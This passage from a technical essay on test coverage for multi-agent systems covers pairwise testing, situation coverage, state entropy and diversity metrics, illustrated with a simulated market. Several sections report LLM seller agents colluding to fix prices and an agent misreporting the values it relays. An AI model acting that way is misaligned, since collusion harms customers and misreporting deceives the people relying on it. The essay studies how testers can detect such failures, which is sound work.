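| 7 | mixed | 10 | off | steady | on |
| 8 | mixed | 30 | off | shock | off |
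| 9 | mixed | 100 | on | steady | off |

Each pair of the three conditions for price-fixing occurs in at least one run in the table. Run 1 has X sellers with private messages, run 3 has X sellers for 100 rounds, and run 9 has private messages for 100 rounds. No run has all three, so the testers see only normal prices even though they reach 100 percent pair coverage.

Suppose the testers swap "on" and "off" throughout the private messages column. All 57 pairs still appear, because the two levels have only traded places. But run 3 now has X sellers, 100 rounds and private messages, and its sellers fix prices. Both sets of nine runs have perfect pair coverage, but only the second finds the failure.

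Covering every triple of levels removes this element of luck. The market has 134 triples, and covering them takes at least 18 runs, because three model mixes, three lengths and the two settings of any on/off factor make 18 combinations, each needing its own run. A well-chosen set of 18 runs is enough, and the failing triple appears in exactly one of those runs.

Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues (2013), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, define two scores for test sets without full coverage. Total t-way coverage is the share of all t-way level combinations that appear in at least one test. Simple t-way coverage is the share of groups of t factors for which every level combination appears. The nine runs above cover 83 of the 134 triples, so their total 3-way coverage is 62 percent. Their simple 3-way coverage is zero because none of the ten groups of three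 factors is fully covered. A reported figure for "3-way coverage" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester names the score.

The same paper applies these measures to spacecraft software with 82 settings, most of them on/off switches. Engineers had written more than 7,000 tests for it, covering normal operation and various faults. These tests covered every combination of values for only 82 percent of the pairs of settings.

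The base choice method starts with the plainest market and changes one factor at a time. In the market example, it takes eight runs, covers 38 of the 57 pairs and misses the price-fixing. But Kuhn and colleagues cite an experiment on five programs with 128 planted faults, in which base choice used fewer tests than two pairwise methods and found as many faults.

### How many factors a software fault involves

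Whether pairs or triples are enough depends on how many conditions must coincide for a failure to appear. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began studying this in 1999. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) call this count the interaction number. For example, a microwave oven failure that occurs only at high power with the timer at 20 minutes has an interaction number of two. They determined interaction numbers from 329 error reports on a NASA system that gathers and stores scientific data, and compared them with earlier studies of other software.

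| Software | Failures that one or two conditions triggered | Most conditions any failure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices recalled in the US (109 cases) | 97% | 4 |
| Early versions of the Mozilla browser and Apache server | more than 70% | 6 |
| NASA data system (329 reports) | 93% | between 4 and 6 |

The NASA percentage comes from *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a NIST guide that also gives 67 percent for a single condition and 98 percent for up to three. The guide warns that pairwise testing may miss 10 to 40 percent or more of a system's faults, and calls it insufficient for mission-critical software. NIST's page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* currently advises testing all 4-way to 6-way combinations. It calls this "effectively exhaustive" but adds that such testing can't guarantee finding every defect.

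The number of tests needed depends far more on t than on the number of factors. The example device in the 2004 paper has 20 inputs with ten possible values each, which makes 10²⁰ combinations. There are about 48 million 4-way combinations, but each test covers 4,845 of them. If tests never overlapped, 10,000 would be enough, but a realistic number is about 20,000. Raising t by one multiplies the minimum by ten, while adding inputs increases the number of tests only slowly.

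The evidence is weaker than the advice might suggest. The medical figures leave out 233 of 342 recalls because the records didn't show how many conditions were involved. Kuhn calls the data "certainly not conclusive" in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, an older NIST page that lists the underlying studies. One of those studies used planted faults.

For agent collectives, the more serious limitation is that the 2004 paper's argument assumes behavior doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. The paper acknowledges this and says the method will probably work less well for software whose behavior does. The market's price-fixing has an interaction number of three only because "100 rounds" stands in for everything the sellers write and do in that time. If the agreement also required one seller to propose a price and another to accept it before a third undercut them both,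 the conditions would include the order of events, which no column in the table records.

### Situation coverage for robots

Before LLM agents existed, researchers who tested robots already had to decide which conditions to count. In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) imagine a delivery robot that swerves off a road to avoid a pile-up. It plans to stop on the grass, but the grass is covered in snow and the robot slides toward a crowd of children. *Situation coverage* uses examples like this to argue that the usual kinds of coverage can miss such faults.

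| Kind of coverage | What the tester counts | Why it can miss the snow |
|---|---|---|
| System | parts, branches or paths of the robot's software | no part of the software deals with snow |
| Requirements | written requirements that tests have checked | nobody wrote a requirement about snow |
| Scenario | planned sequences of events | the tester plans only a few, and the robot leaves the planned sequence when it swerves |
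| Situation | combinations of terrain, weather, other road users and so on | it includes snow if the tester lists it |

Situation coverage is the share of possible situations that tests have included. A situation is a starting state together with rules for how things develop from there, so the robot and its surroundings can react to each other. Alexander and colleagues hope that listing the components of situations, such as kinds of weather and terrain, will reveal requirements that nobody wrote down. Testers who write tests directly may repeat the programmers' wrong assumptions, but they expect testers who define tests indirectly, by listing components, to make different mistakes from the programmers. The method still can't cover a condition such as snow unless somebody thinks to list it.

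They describe a macro and a micro version. Macro coverage is based on the setup, such as whether the map contains trees or a humpback bridge. Micro coverage is based on small events during the run, such as the robot overtaking a parked car. Testers can easily arrange macro coverage because they control the setup. Micro coverage is harder because they have to predict what will happen during a run from its starting conditions. It is also harder to satisfy with trivial tests, whereas a set of easy runs, each with one new object on the map, could achieve full macro coverage.

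Any such scheme assumes that the robot behaves alike, or at least fails alike, in all situations that share a cell. Alexander and colleagues call this assumption a uniformity hypothesis. Without it, one run can't represent the rest of its cell. They think a tester needs a reason to believe it, which might come from experience with similar systems, an abstract model of the robot, or a step-by-step refinement of a description of its surroundings. They also say that nobody should rely on situation coverage alone.

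### A simulated car and seven planted faults

*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) tested the idea on a car that drives through a random road network to a target while avoiding parked and moving cars. It defined cells by three distances: from the target to the previous junction, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the car's starting point to the target. Each distance had six levels, which gave 216 cells.

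Hawkins and Alexander's test generator drew road maps at random, ran those that fell into an empty cell, and discarded the rest. It ran each map it kept seven times, with a different planted fault each time, such as halving the range at which the car looks for road markings. After 20,000 candidate maps, the generator had filled about 170 cells, or 80 percent of the total. A second generator had the same computing time but ran every map it drew. They repeated the comparison five times.

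| Average result | Guided by coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Cells reached | 80% | 36% |
| Planted faults found by the whole set of maps | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | 27% | 20% |
| Faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |

Coverage more than doubled, but the number of faults found stayed the same. In further tests with coverage between 38 and 68 percent, coverage explained only about 17 percent of the variation in how often runs found a fault (r² = 0.17). Two faults that affect overtaking appeared in more runs on the guided maps, by 16 percentage points. Hawkins and Alexander think this is because those maps had longer journeys, which gave the car more chances to overtake.

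This doesn't settle whether situation coverage works. The car was so immature that about a third of runs included an accident with no planted fault. To get a clear signal, Hawkins and Alexander kept only seven of their 20 planted faults, choosing ones that were easy to trigger. Random maps found all seven, so the guided maps couldn't find more. The experiment also couldn't test the uniformity hypothesis on the guided maps, because the program kept only one map per cell.

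The result is even less informative about collectives, because all three distances describe the target's position and none describes what the other cars do. A comparable mistake in the market would be to define cells by the goods on sale and ignore the sellers.

### Several pedestrians and one car

*Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) gives the other agents a larger role. In its simulation, a car drives along a straight, 99-metre, two-lane road while one to five pedestrians move nearby. The study compares six kinds of pedestrian and runs 500 tests for each combination of kind and number. Some pedestrians choose actions at random, some start to cross when the car comes within a set distance, and some "vote" so that only one of them crosses. The most sophisticated either learn by trial and error, using Q-learning,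 or plan ahead.

A test counts as interesting if a pedestrian enters the car's path while the car can still avoid a collision. Random pedestrians had by far the highest coverage of possible actions and high situation coverage, but they produced the fewest interesting tests.

| Kind of pedestrian | Interesting tests with one pedestrian | With five |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.8% | 22.8% |
| Crosses when the car is near | 11.2% | 38.6% |
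| Votes on who crosses | 11.2% | 34.0% |
| Q-learning | 16.0% | 40.2% |

The study's design exaggerates the conflict between achieving high coverage and producing interesting tests. Each test ends as soon as it becomes interesting, so pedestrians who quickly create a dangerous moment have less time to add new situations. Franco-Vivo gives this as the reason the more capable pedestrians had lower situation coverage when there were few pedestrians. The study also leaves out whether the car passed or failed, so it can't connect coverage with failures.

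It does show that a random agent can raise a coverage score by reaching situations that don't challenge the system under test. In the market, a seller that named random prices would produce many new price combinations but would be very bad at keeping to an agreement.

Voting is the only design in which the pedestrians have to coordinate. A test with a single pedestrian would show no difference between voting and the distance rule. With five, voting led to fewer interesting tests, because only one pedestrian crossed.

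Self-driving cars are easier to test systematically than agent collectives, because roads and traffic rules give testers a shared list of conditions. Yet in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, Tahir and Alexander (2021) found no standard testing procedure even for these cars. They searched the literature up to August 2019 and found 26 papers that used some form of coverage to verify and validate (V&V) autonomous vehicles or similar systems.

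### Cells against random testing

The weak result for the simulated car fits an older debate among software researchers about whether partition testing, which divides inputs into cells, beats drawing the same number of tests at random. Duran and Ntafos found in 1984 that random testing did nearly as well, and Hamlet and Taylor reached a similar conclusion in 1990. In 1991, Weyuker and Jeng showed mathematically that either method can do better, depending on how the failures are distributed among the cells.

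In the market, for example, four of the 72 combinations of settings fail, so one run with random settings has a 1 in 18 chance of finding the price-fixing, and n random runs have a chance of 1 − (17/18)ⁿ. Now suppose the testers use partition testing, dividing the 72 combinations into cells and running one random combination from each.

| How the testers divide the 72 combinations | Runs | Chance of finding the failure with cells | Chance with the same number of random runs |
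|---|---|---|---|
| Three cells, by length | 3 | 17% | 16% |
| Five cells: one for all 100-round runs, and four for the shorter runs, split by length and demand | 5 | 17% | 25% |
| 18 cells, by seller models, private messages and length | 18 | 100% | 64% |

Dividing by length alone hardly helps. All four failing combinations are among the 24 with 100 rounds, so the run from that cell has a 1 in 6 chance of hitting one. The five-cell division does worse than random selection because four of its five runs go to short markets, where no combination fails. Weyuker and Jeng proved that a division can't do worse than random selection if all cells are the same size and get the same number of runs. In practice, some conditions occur far more often than others, so real use can reach cells with equal numbers of combinations at very different rates.

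With 18 cells, one cell contains only failing combinations, so a single run there will find the failure. But the testers could draw that cell only if they already suspected those three factors mattered. Partition testing helps when the boundaries between cells separate failures from ordinary behavior. When failures are spread evenly over the cells, as the easy faults in the simulated car seem to have been, random runs do about as well.

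### Which factors deserve to define cells

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence about which factors matter for LLM collectives. They built 15 simulated scenarios, each designed to show a particular failure, such as sellers keeping prices high or a group overruling its experts. Within a scenario, they changed features such as rewards, group make-up or signs of authority, and ran each version several times.

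| Scenario | What changed | Runs of each version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents in a chain choose a medical treatment | whether the last two agents' prompts stress that the third, a biased senior doctor, is very experienced | 10 | wrong treatment in 0 runs without the remark and 10 with it |
| Three agents divide up the steps of a project | how many steps pay badly for the time they take | 3 | with two such steps, the project failed in all 3 runs |
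| Three agents with conflicting customs plan a festival | whether the agent that summarizes the discussion also suggests compromises | 3 | steady agreement in all 3 runs with suggestions; without them, only 1 run reached the threshold, and only at times |
| A moderator chooses between two repairs for a phone | which side has the majority, and which repair the moderator prefers at first | 4 | when the majority disagreed with the moderator, it switched in 3 of 4 runs in one version and all 4 in the other |

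The remark about the doctor had the largest effect, although the agents kept the same roles and medical evidence and the second agent had already recommended the correct treatment. This is a problem for scenario cells because prompt wording has no natural list of levels. Huang and colleagues say they hold prompts fixed while changing how the agents interact, yet the medical and festival scenarios both change a prompt's wording. A practical cell would have to use a feature that many wordings share, such as whether any prompt describes one agent as more trustworthy than the others. A person or another language model would then have to judge which prompts have that feature.

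Rewards and fees are easier to divide into levels. In one scenario, three agents need a total of 30 hours on a shared computer that is cheap to use for only 20 hours. An agent that has finished a stage of its job may move another agent to the front of the queue. When this was free, two agents tended to help each other and use up the cheap hours, leaving the third unable to finish. An $80 charge made the two stop helping each other sooner and led to fewer such failures. The fee is a natural factor to include in the denominator because the developers set it and can list the values they might choose.

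Two levels may not be enough, though. Huang and colleagues report that agents did well when their assignments were very clear or very vague, and worst in between. They also report that in one version of a bargaining scenario, deals almost ceased when the seller knew a moderate amount about the buyer's position. A tester who ran only the extremes would miss both effects. However, they note that their bargaining data don't establish which records of agreement belong to which version, so that result needs repeating.

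Small pilot experiments like these could help a tester choose which factors to keep, by showing which ones change the failure rate. They are more useful when they test factors in combination, but most of these scenarios change one thing at a time. In the market, a pilot that did so from the plainest setup would miss the price-fixing, as base choice does, and the tester would drop the three factors that matter. The phone scenario is a better model for a pilot because it tests all four combinations of the majority's preference and the moderator's first preference. The moderator's switching depended on whether the two disagreed, which neither factor reveals alone.

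Huang and colleagues also chose their factors with a suspected failure in mind. This is sensible when testing for a known danger, and it matches the suggestion by Alexander and colleagues that past experience can justify a choice of cells, but it doesn't help testers find failures that nobody has thought of. In the scenario where an agent relays information to a colleague, the agent misreported values in all eight runs. Every run used the same setup, so the result shows that the setup is risky but not which of its features a tester should vary.

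### When runs in the same cell end differently

One scenario by Huang and colleagues closely resembles the market. Three LLM sellers offer identical goods that cost them 10 per unit, and the lowest price wins each sale. In each of ten rounds, every seller names a price and may send the others a message. No prompt mentions cooperation. A run counts as collusive if prices rise over the ten rounds or stay at about 15 or more.

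One of five runs was collusive with a basic prompt, none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and three of five with that advice plus a patient, reward-seeking personality. The difference between the last two prompts may be luck, because even if the personality had no effect, all three collusive runs would fall in its group about one time in 12.

The variation within each group is a more direct problem for coverage. Five runs had the same sellers, rules and prompt, so any division a tester could make in advance would put them in the same cell. Three of the five ended in collusion, so a tester who ran that cell once and marked it as covered would have about a 40 percent chance of missing the problem.

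One answer is to replace the uniformity hypothesis with a weaker assumption, that all runs in a cell have the same probability of failure. The tester then has to run each cell repeatedly. If a failure occurs in one run out of five, the tester needs 14 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Running each of the market's 72 cells 14 times would take 1,008 runs, and the 18-run set that covers every triple would grow to 252.

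Even this weaker assumption can fail, because a cell describes only the start of a run, and the agents then create conditions for one another. Suppose the X sellers keep to a high price as long as nobody undercuts it. In one run, a seller happens to try a discount in round 20, the others match it, and competition returns. In another run with the same settings, nobody tries a discount and the high price lasts to round 100. If memory is on, the first run can also affect later ones, since the sellers may remember that an agreement collapsed. The calculation above would then no longer hold, because it treats the fourteen runs in a cell as independent.

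Smaller cells don't solve this, since the tester can set the number of rounds but can't arrange a spontaneous discount in round 20 without interfering with the sellers. The micro version of situation coverage comes closer, because it is based on what happened during the run. In the market, a tester could record whether any seller proposed a price, whether another accepted it, and whether anyone broke the agreement. Those events would distinguish the two runs that fall in the same one of the 72 cells.

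## Measuring which joint states were visited

A scenario cell describes how the testers set up a run, and a state describes the run at one moment after it starts. In the market, a state could be the price level that each seller charges in a given round. State coverage is the share of possible states that the runs reached. A stricter measure also accounts for how evenly the runs spread over those states, because a state that came up once in a thousand rounds has barely been tested.

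### Visitation entropy

Suppose the testers sort one seller's prices into low, medium and high. Over a set of runs, the seller spends 60 percent of the rounds at the low level, 30 percent at medium and 10 percent at high. Visitation entropy turns these shares into a single number:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of rounds spent in a state, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ is the sum over all states. The three levels contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so H is about 0.90. The maximum for three states is ln 3, or about 1.10, which the seller would reach by spending a third of the rounds at each level. A seller that never changed its price would have an H of zero.

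Entropy can differ sharply from plain state coverage. A seller that spends 98 of 100 rounds at the low level and one round at each of the others has reached all three levels, so its state coverage is 100 percent, but its entropy is only 0.11.

The measure comes from research on exploration in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, suggested that a natural goal for an agent that has not yet been given a reward is to visit all states as evenly as possible. Their algorithm keeps a growing collection of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. It estimates how often the collection reaches each state, sets a temporary reward that is highest for the states reached least, trains a new policy to earn that reward, and adds the policy to the collection.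 They proved that repeating these steps brings the entropy close to the highest value the environment allows, provided the estimates and the training are accurate enough.

Testers similarly don't know where a system's faults are, so they want to see as much of it as they can. Researchers who test reinforcement-learning agents have tended to adopt this goal without using the formula. They count distinct states or reward a test program for finding new ones.

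### Full coverage for each agent, almost none for the group

Suppose each of the market's six traders is always in one of four states: waiting, making an offer, bargaining or closing a deal. A joint state is one combination of all six agents' states, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 joint states. Now suppose the traders move in lockstep, so that all six wait, then all six make an offer, and so on. Every agent has visited all of its own states, but the group has visited only four joint states, or about 0.1 percent of the total.

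| How the six agents behave | Entropy of each agent's states | Joint states visited | Entropy of the joint states |
|---|---|---|---|
| In lockstep | 1.39 (the maximum) | 4 of 4,096 | 1.39 |
| Independently, over a very long time | 1.39 (the maximum) | all 4,096 | 8.32 (the maximum) |

The individual scores are identical, so a tester can't use them to tell which of the two groups took part. Lockstep is the worst case, because joint entropy can never be lower than the entropy of any one agent's states. If a failure occurs only when two traders try to close a deal while a third is still waiting, the lockstep runs will never reach it.

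This problem concerns agents within a single run. *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) distinguishes agents that share an environment, whose paths depend on one another, from agents that explore separate copies of it. Separate runs of the market are like separate copies, unless the traders remember earlier runs. Testers can therefore pool the visits from different runs, but must record the agents within each run together.

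*Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration* (Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli, 2025) compares three ways of applying entropy to several agents. Its motivating example is a team of robots searching a collapsed building. Sending every robot through the whole building would waste time, but a robot that ignores the others may never get into areas that take two robots to reach. The table applies the three measures to a market in which one seller always charges the low price, another the medium price, and the third the high price.

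| Measure | What it is based on | Score in this market |
|---|---|---|
| Joint entropy | combinations of all the agents' states | 0 |
| Individual entropy | each agent's states, separately | 0 for each seller |
| Mixture entropy | all the agents' visits pooled, as if a single agent had made them | 1.10 (the maximum) |

Mixture entropy suits robots that divide up a building, but it can be badly misleading for a tester, since this market never changes and still gets the top score. Zamboni and colleagues proved that the mixture entropy can exceed the joint entropy by at most ln N, where N is the number of agents. For the six traders, that limit is ln 6, or 1.79, and their mixture entropy can't go above 1.39, so the result allows their joint entropy to be zero.

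Joint states also take many more runs to measure. Entropy measured over a few runs can differ from entropy over a very large number, and Zamboni and colleagues derived an upper limit on the difference. To keep that limit constant, the number of runs must grow in proportion to the number of states. The six traders have 1,024 times as many joint states as a single trader has states, so they would need 1,024 times as many runs. A single 100-round run can reach at most 100 joint states, so its entropy can't exceed ln 100, or about 4.6.

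Agents can reach high joint entropy without exploring well. Zamboni and colleagues trained pairs of simulated agents to move around two rooms. The door between the rooms stays open only while one agent stands on a switch, so each agent needs the other to get through. In runs of 50 steps, agents trained to maximize joint entropy scored well on it but didn't coordinate to explore the rooms evenly. Agents trained on individual entropy stayed in a limited area, while those trained on mixture entropy split up and explored more efficiently.

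Zamboni and colleagues explain the high joint scores by the size of the joint state space. If the first room had ten positions, for example, two agents could form 100 pairs of positions there and enter a new joint state at each of the 50 steps without going near the switch. The experiment used only two agents and four repetitions and aimed to improve training, so it doesn't show which kind of entropy would reveal more failures.

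### Choosing what counts as a state

All of these calculations require a definition of a state. Bhardwaj defines an agent's state as its position in the workflow, the current values of its variables, and a hash of the recent conversation. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing a single word produces a different code. Two moments in a conversation between LLM agents would therefore almost never count as the same state, and every new run would seem to reach new states.

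The remedy is a state abstraction, a rule that sorts detailed states into a limited number of classes. Even for the prices of three sellers, the choice of rule greatly changes the denominator. In the table, each seller can name one of ten prices.

| What the rule records | Number of joint states |
|---|---|
| The exact price of each seller | 1,000 |
| The price level (low, medium or high) of each seller | 27 |
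| How many sellers are at each level | 10 |
| Whether all three are at the high level | 2 |

A 100-round run can cover at most 10 percent of the states under the first rule, while two rounds can give full coverage under the last. The last rule would draw attention to price-fixing, but it would miss sellers who agreed to divide up the customers instead. All four rules leave out messages and demand, so none can distinguish an agreement on high prices from a shortage.

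Any such rule relies on the uniformity hypothesis, which is as hard to justify for classes of states as for scenario cells.

Testers choose the rule, and sometimes they have to simplify drastically. Hazan and colleagues divided the states of two simple control problems into grids of 90 and 64 cells. They also tested a simulated robot called Ant, whose state consists of 29 numbers. They reduced these to seven, partly by combining them at random, and divided the result into bins, which still gave about 194 million cells. Each estimate of how often the robot visited each cell used 100,000 steps, which could reach at most 0.05 percent of the grid. To show the robot's progress, they counted the distinct positions it reached on the ground.

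Bhardwaj's framework doesn't require a list of possible states at all. It computes state coverage as

1 − exp(−n/λ)

where n is the number of distinct classes of state that the tests have reached, and λ is the number that a tester would expect for this type of agent. The score rises quickly at first and then more slowly. With λ at 50, the first 50 states bring it to 63 percent, and the next 50 add only 23 points. The choice of λ matters as much as the testing:

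| λ | Score after reaching 50 states | States needed for a score of 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 86% | about 58 |
| 50 | 63% | about 115 |
| 100 | 39% | about 230 |

The formula's score never reaches 100 percent. If an agent has exactly 50 states and the tests reach all of them, the score with λ at 50 is still 63 percent, and a team that requires 90 percent can never release the agent. The score can also be too high. If a team sets λ at 50 because its pilot runs found 50 states, and later tests reach 150, the score is 95 percent even if thousands of states remain unvisited.

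Bhardwaj recommends setting λ from initial test runs and acknowledges that this is a "chicken-and-egg problem", because the metric depends on a number that only testing can supply. In the market, a pilot of 10-round runs would produce a λ that fits short runs, and the score would look good before any run was long enough for price-fixing. Unlike entropy, the formula also leaves out how often the runs visited each state.

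### State coverage of trained agents

The most practical attempts to measure state coverage come from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the agent's actions. Developers usually judge such agents by the rewards they earn. Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this assumes random variation in the simulator will cover the state space.

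Kusari's method collects the states from a batch of training episodes and places them on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a technique that tries to keep similar items close together. It then lays a grid over the map, with a cell size chosen by the user, and calculates the fraction of cells that are occupied. Kusari calls the result Approximate Pseudo-Coverage, where "pseudo" means that more is better but there is no exact upper limit.

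One test was Cartpole, a standard exercise in which an agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. After 600 episodes of ordinary training, the map still had gaps. Kusari then chose the starting states, some from unexplored regions and others near the starts that had earned the highest rewards. Over 50 repetitions, this raised coverage by 19.5 percent and reward by 42.3 percent after 1,000 episodes. The gain in reward may not come from coverage, since the method also steered training toward promising starts.

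The method's weak point is its denominator, because the grid extends only as far as the states the agent has already reached and any unexplored region beyond them isn't counted. t-SNE also arranges each batch of states separately, so the same cell can represent different states in different batches, yet the method adds up the occupied cells from all of them. Kusari also tried the method in a highway simulation, where the state lists the positions and speeds of several cars. That is close to a joint state, but only one car learned while the others followed fixed driving rules. The published results compare one run with the method to one without it.

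*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of tests for simplified Atari games by counting distinct states, without dividing by a total. Each test was a game position, and a policy failed if its game ended within ten steps. One set held the 2,500 hardest tests that at least one of 15 trained policies could pass. For the other, Betten and colleagues grouped the tests by how differently the policies played them and how confident the policies were, then kept the hardest in each group. They then ran 20 other policies on both sets.

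| Game | Distinct states per test, hardest 2,500 | Distinct states per test, hardest of each type |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| Breakout | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Seaquest | 11.3 | 16.2 |
| Space Invaders | 2.3 | 30.9 |

Sorting by type raised the count in three games, most of all in Space Invaders. The figure there is probably very low because the hardest tests end almost immediately, so the policies visit few states. If so, a tester who selected tests by state count would tend to discard those that expose a failure fastest.

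Betten and colleagues also used entropy, but applied it to passes instead of states, measuring how evenly the passes were spread over the 20 policies. The maximum is ln 20, or about 3.0. In Asterix, one policy accounted for 91 percent of the passes on the 2,500 hardest tests, while passes on the sorted tests were spread almost evenly. Entropy is useful here because it shows when a set of tests challenges nearly all the policies but fails to challenge one.

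*Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues, 2025) uses two agents to test Lab Recruits by exploring it. In this maze game, buttons open and close doors. One agent acts, while the other only watches from elsewhere in the maze and shares what it sees. The acting agent earns more reward the less its current view resembles anything in its memory.

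Ferdous and colleagues measured which positions of the doors and buttons the agents had covered, which connections between buttons and doors they had used, and which parts of the maze they had explored. Their sample level has three doors and four buttons, each with two positions, so there are 14 positions to cover. Together, the seven objects have 2⁷ = 128 joint states. If the level's wiring allowed it, the agents could cover all 14 positions by visiting only two joint states, one with every door open and every button pressed, and the other with every door closed and no button pressed.

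The pair of agents covered significantly more door and button positions than a single agent on nine of the 12 levels with results. On the largest levels, coverage never got much above 55 percent. Ferdous and colleagues left the search for bugs to future work, and Kusari didn't count failures either. Higher coverage in these two studies therefore means only that the agents saw more of the simulation.

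### Entropy as a stopping rule

A team could stop testing when entropy reaches a target or stops rising. Setting a target requires a known maximum, and a collective may be unable to reach the theoretical one. The six traders in lockstep have a joint entropy of 1.39, against a theoretical maximum of 8.32. That could mean that the tests were poor, or that the traders' instructions make any other joint state impossible.

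Entropy also treats all states as equally important. The seller who charged low, medium and high prices 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time scored 0.90, and would score the same if the shares for low and high were swapped. But if high prices are the danger, the swapped runs would be far more useful.

Hazan and colleagues allow for this by replacing even visits with a target distribution, which sets the share of visits each state should receive. The gap between the actual shares p and the target shares q is Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero when they match exactly. Suppose the testers want 20 percent of rounds at low prices, 20 percent at medium and 60 percent at high. The original runs have a gap of 0.60, and the runs with the shares swapped have a gap of 0.05. This solves the problem only if the testers already know, or at least suspect, which states are dangerous.

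Waiting for the entropy to level off doesn't require a target, but a plateau may only mean that the test agents have stopped exploring. Ferdous and colleagues think the single agent in their experiment sometimes got stuck in one part of the maze. On one small level, it finished sooner than the pair and covered much less. A tester who had used only the single agent could have mistaken its final score for the most that could be covered on that level. Similarly, the entropy of 10-round runs of the market would level off without the price-fixing ever appearing.

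A collective failure can lower the entropy. Suppose the three sellers try a different combination of price levels in each of the first 20 rounds, then settle on high prices for the remaining 80. That run has an entropy of about 1.1, while a competitive run spread evenly over 20 combinations has an entropy of 3.0. A tester who selects runs for high entropy would keep the competitive run and drop the one with price-fixing.

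Finally, entropy doesn't depend on the order of the states. In one 100-round run, all three sellers charge low prices for 50 rounds and high prices for the next 50. In another, they switch together between low and high every round. Both runs have an entropy of 0.69, though the first looks like an agreement that held and the second like one that kept collapsing. Testers can distinguish the two by including the previous round's prices in the state, but that increases the number of joint states from 27 to 729, and from 4,096 to nearly 17 million for the six traders. Even then, testers would miss a proposal in round 3 that another seller accepts in round 40 unless they looked at the whole trajectory.

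## Measuring how varied the observed behaviour was

State coverage ignores the order in which a run's states occur. Testers can capture that order by comparing whole trajectories and measuring how much they differ. Researchers call this behavioral diversity, but they also use the term for how much the agents within one collective differ from each other. In the earlier market, the three sellers always charge a low, a medium and a high price. Over 100 runs, the sellers behave very differently from each other, but the runs are identical, so 99 of them show no new behaviour.

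### Differences among the agents in one run

Roboticists wanted to know whether teams do better when their members specialize, so they needed a way to measure specialization. Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, began by sorting robots into groups that behave alike and applying the entropy formula to each group's share of the team, p:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A team of four with three robots of one kind and one of another scores H = 0.81, and a team of four different robots scores H = 2. Balch applied this measure to simulated soccer robots that learned by trial and error. In teams where every robot earned a reward for any goal the team scored, the robots took up different roles (H = 1.5) and outscored a fixed opponent by six goals to four on average. In teams where each robot earned rewards only for its own goals, all four learned the same attacking role (H = 0) and lost by four to six.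 Balch also reports that uniform teams did better at some other tasks.

The formula treats any difference between groups as total, however small it is. Hierarchic social entropy corrects this. It starts with a difference score between 0 and 1 for each pair of agents, which is the share of situations in which the two would act differently, weighted by how often they meet each situation. It then groups agents that differ by no more than a threshold h, computes the entropy H(h) of those groups, and adds up the results for every threshold from 0 to 1:

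S = ∫₀¹ H(h) dh

Suppose sellers A and B differ by 0.2, and seller C differs from each of them by 0.6. For thresholds below 0.2, there are three groups and the entropy is 1.58. Between 0.2 and 0.6, A and B form one group and the entropy is 0.92. Above 0.6, everyone is in one group and it is zero. So S = 0.2 × 1.58 + 0.4 × 0.92, or about 0.68. If C differed from the others by 0.9, S would rise to 0.96. (Balch's own example with three robots uses 0.81 where the formula gives 0.92, so its totals are slightly too low.)

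Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, proposed a simpler summary for teams of learning agents, the average difference over all pairs:

SND = 2 Σ d(i, j) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of agents, and the sum covers each pair once. For the three sellers above, the formula gives (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3, or 0.47. Bettini and colleagues also changed the measure of the difference d, because their agents choose actions partly at random. They compare two agents' probability distributions over actions using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other. Two sellers whose prices vary in the same way around averages of 12 and 15 would be 3 apart.

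The two measures change differently as a team grows. In one set of experiments, Bettini and colleagues trained simulated robots to travel to goals, and robots with the same goal learned to behave alike.

| Team | Hierarchic social entropy | System Neural Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 robots, each with its own goal | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 robots, each with its own goal | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| 8 robots sharing 2 goals | 1.9 | 0.8 |

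Hierarchic social entropy rises as more kinds of behavior appear, while System Neural Diversity falls as more agents duplicate one another. This fall could be a useful warning of monoculture collapse, in which similar agents all fail on the same input.

Bettini and colleagues designed System Neural Diversity to reveal properties of a team that can't be seen from its rewards. In one task, two simulated robots carried an unevenly loaded bar through a gap. Pairs that shared one policy and pairs that learned separate policies both earned the maximum reward, but System Neural Diversity was much higher for the pairs with separate policies. Those pairs were also more robust when the researchers added noise to the robots' observations.

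Both measures depend on which situations the agents have met. Bettini and colleagues leave out situations that the agents are unlikely to have seen in training, because the agents' behavior there may be undefined. Two sellers that differ only in how they would respond to a proposal to raise prices therefore count as identical until some run includes such a proposal. Balch also assumes that an agent always acts the same way in the same situation, and leaves robots whose actions depend on earlier events for future work. LLM agents can act differently in the same situation, and their actions can depend on earlier events.

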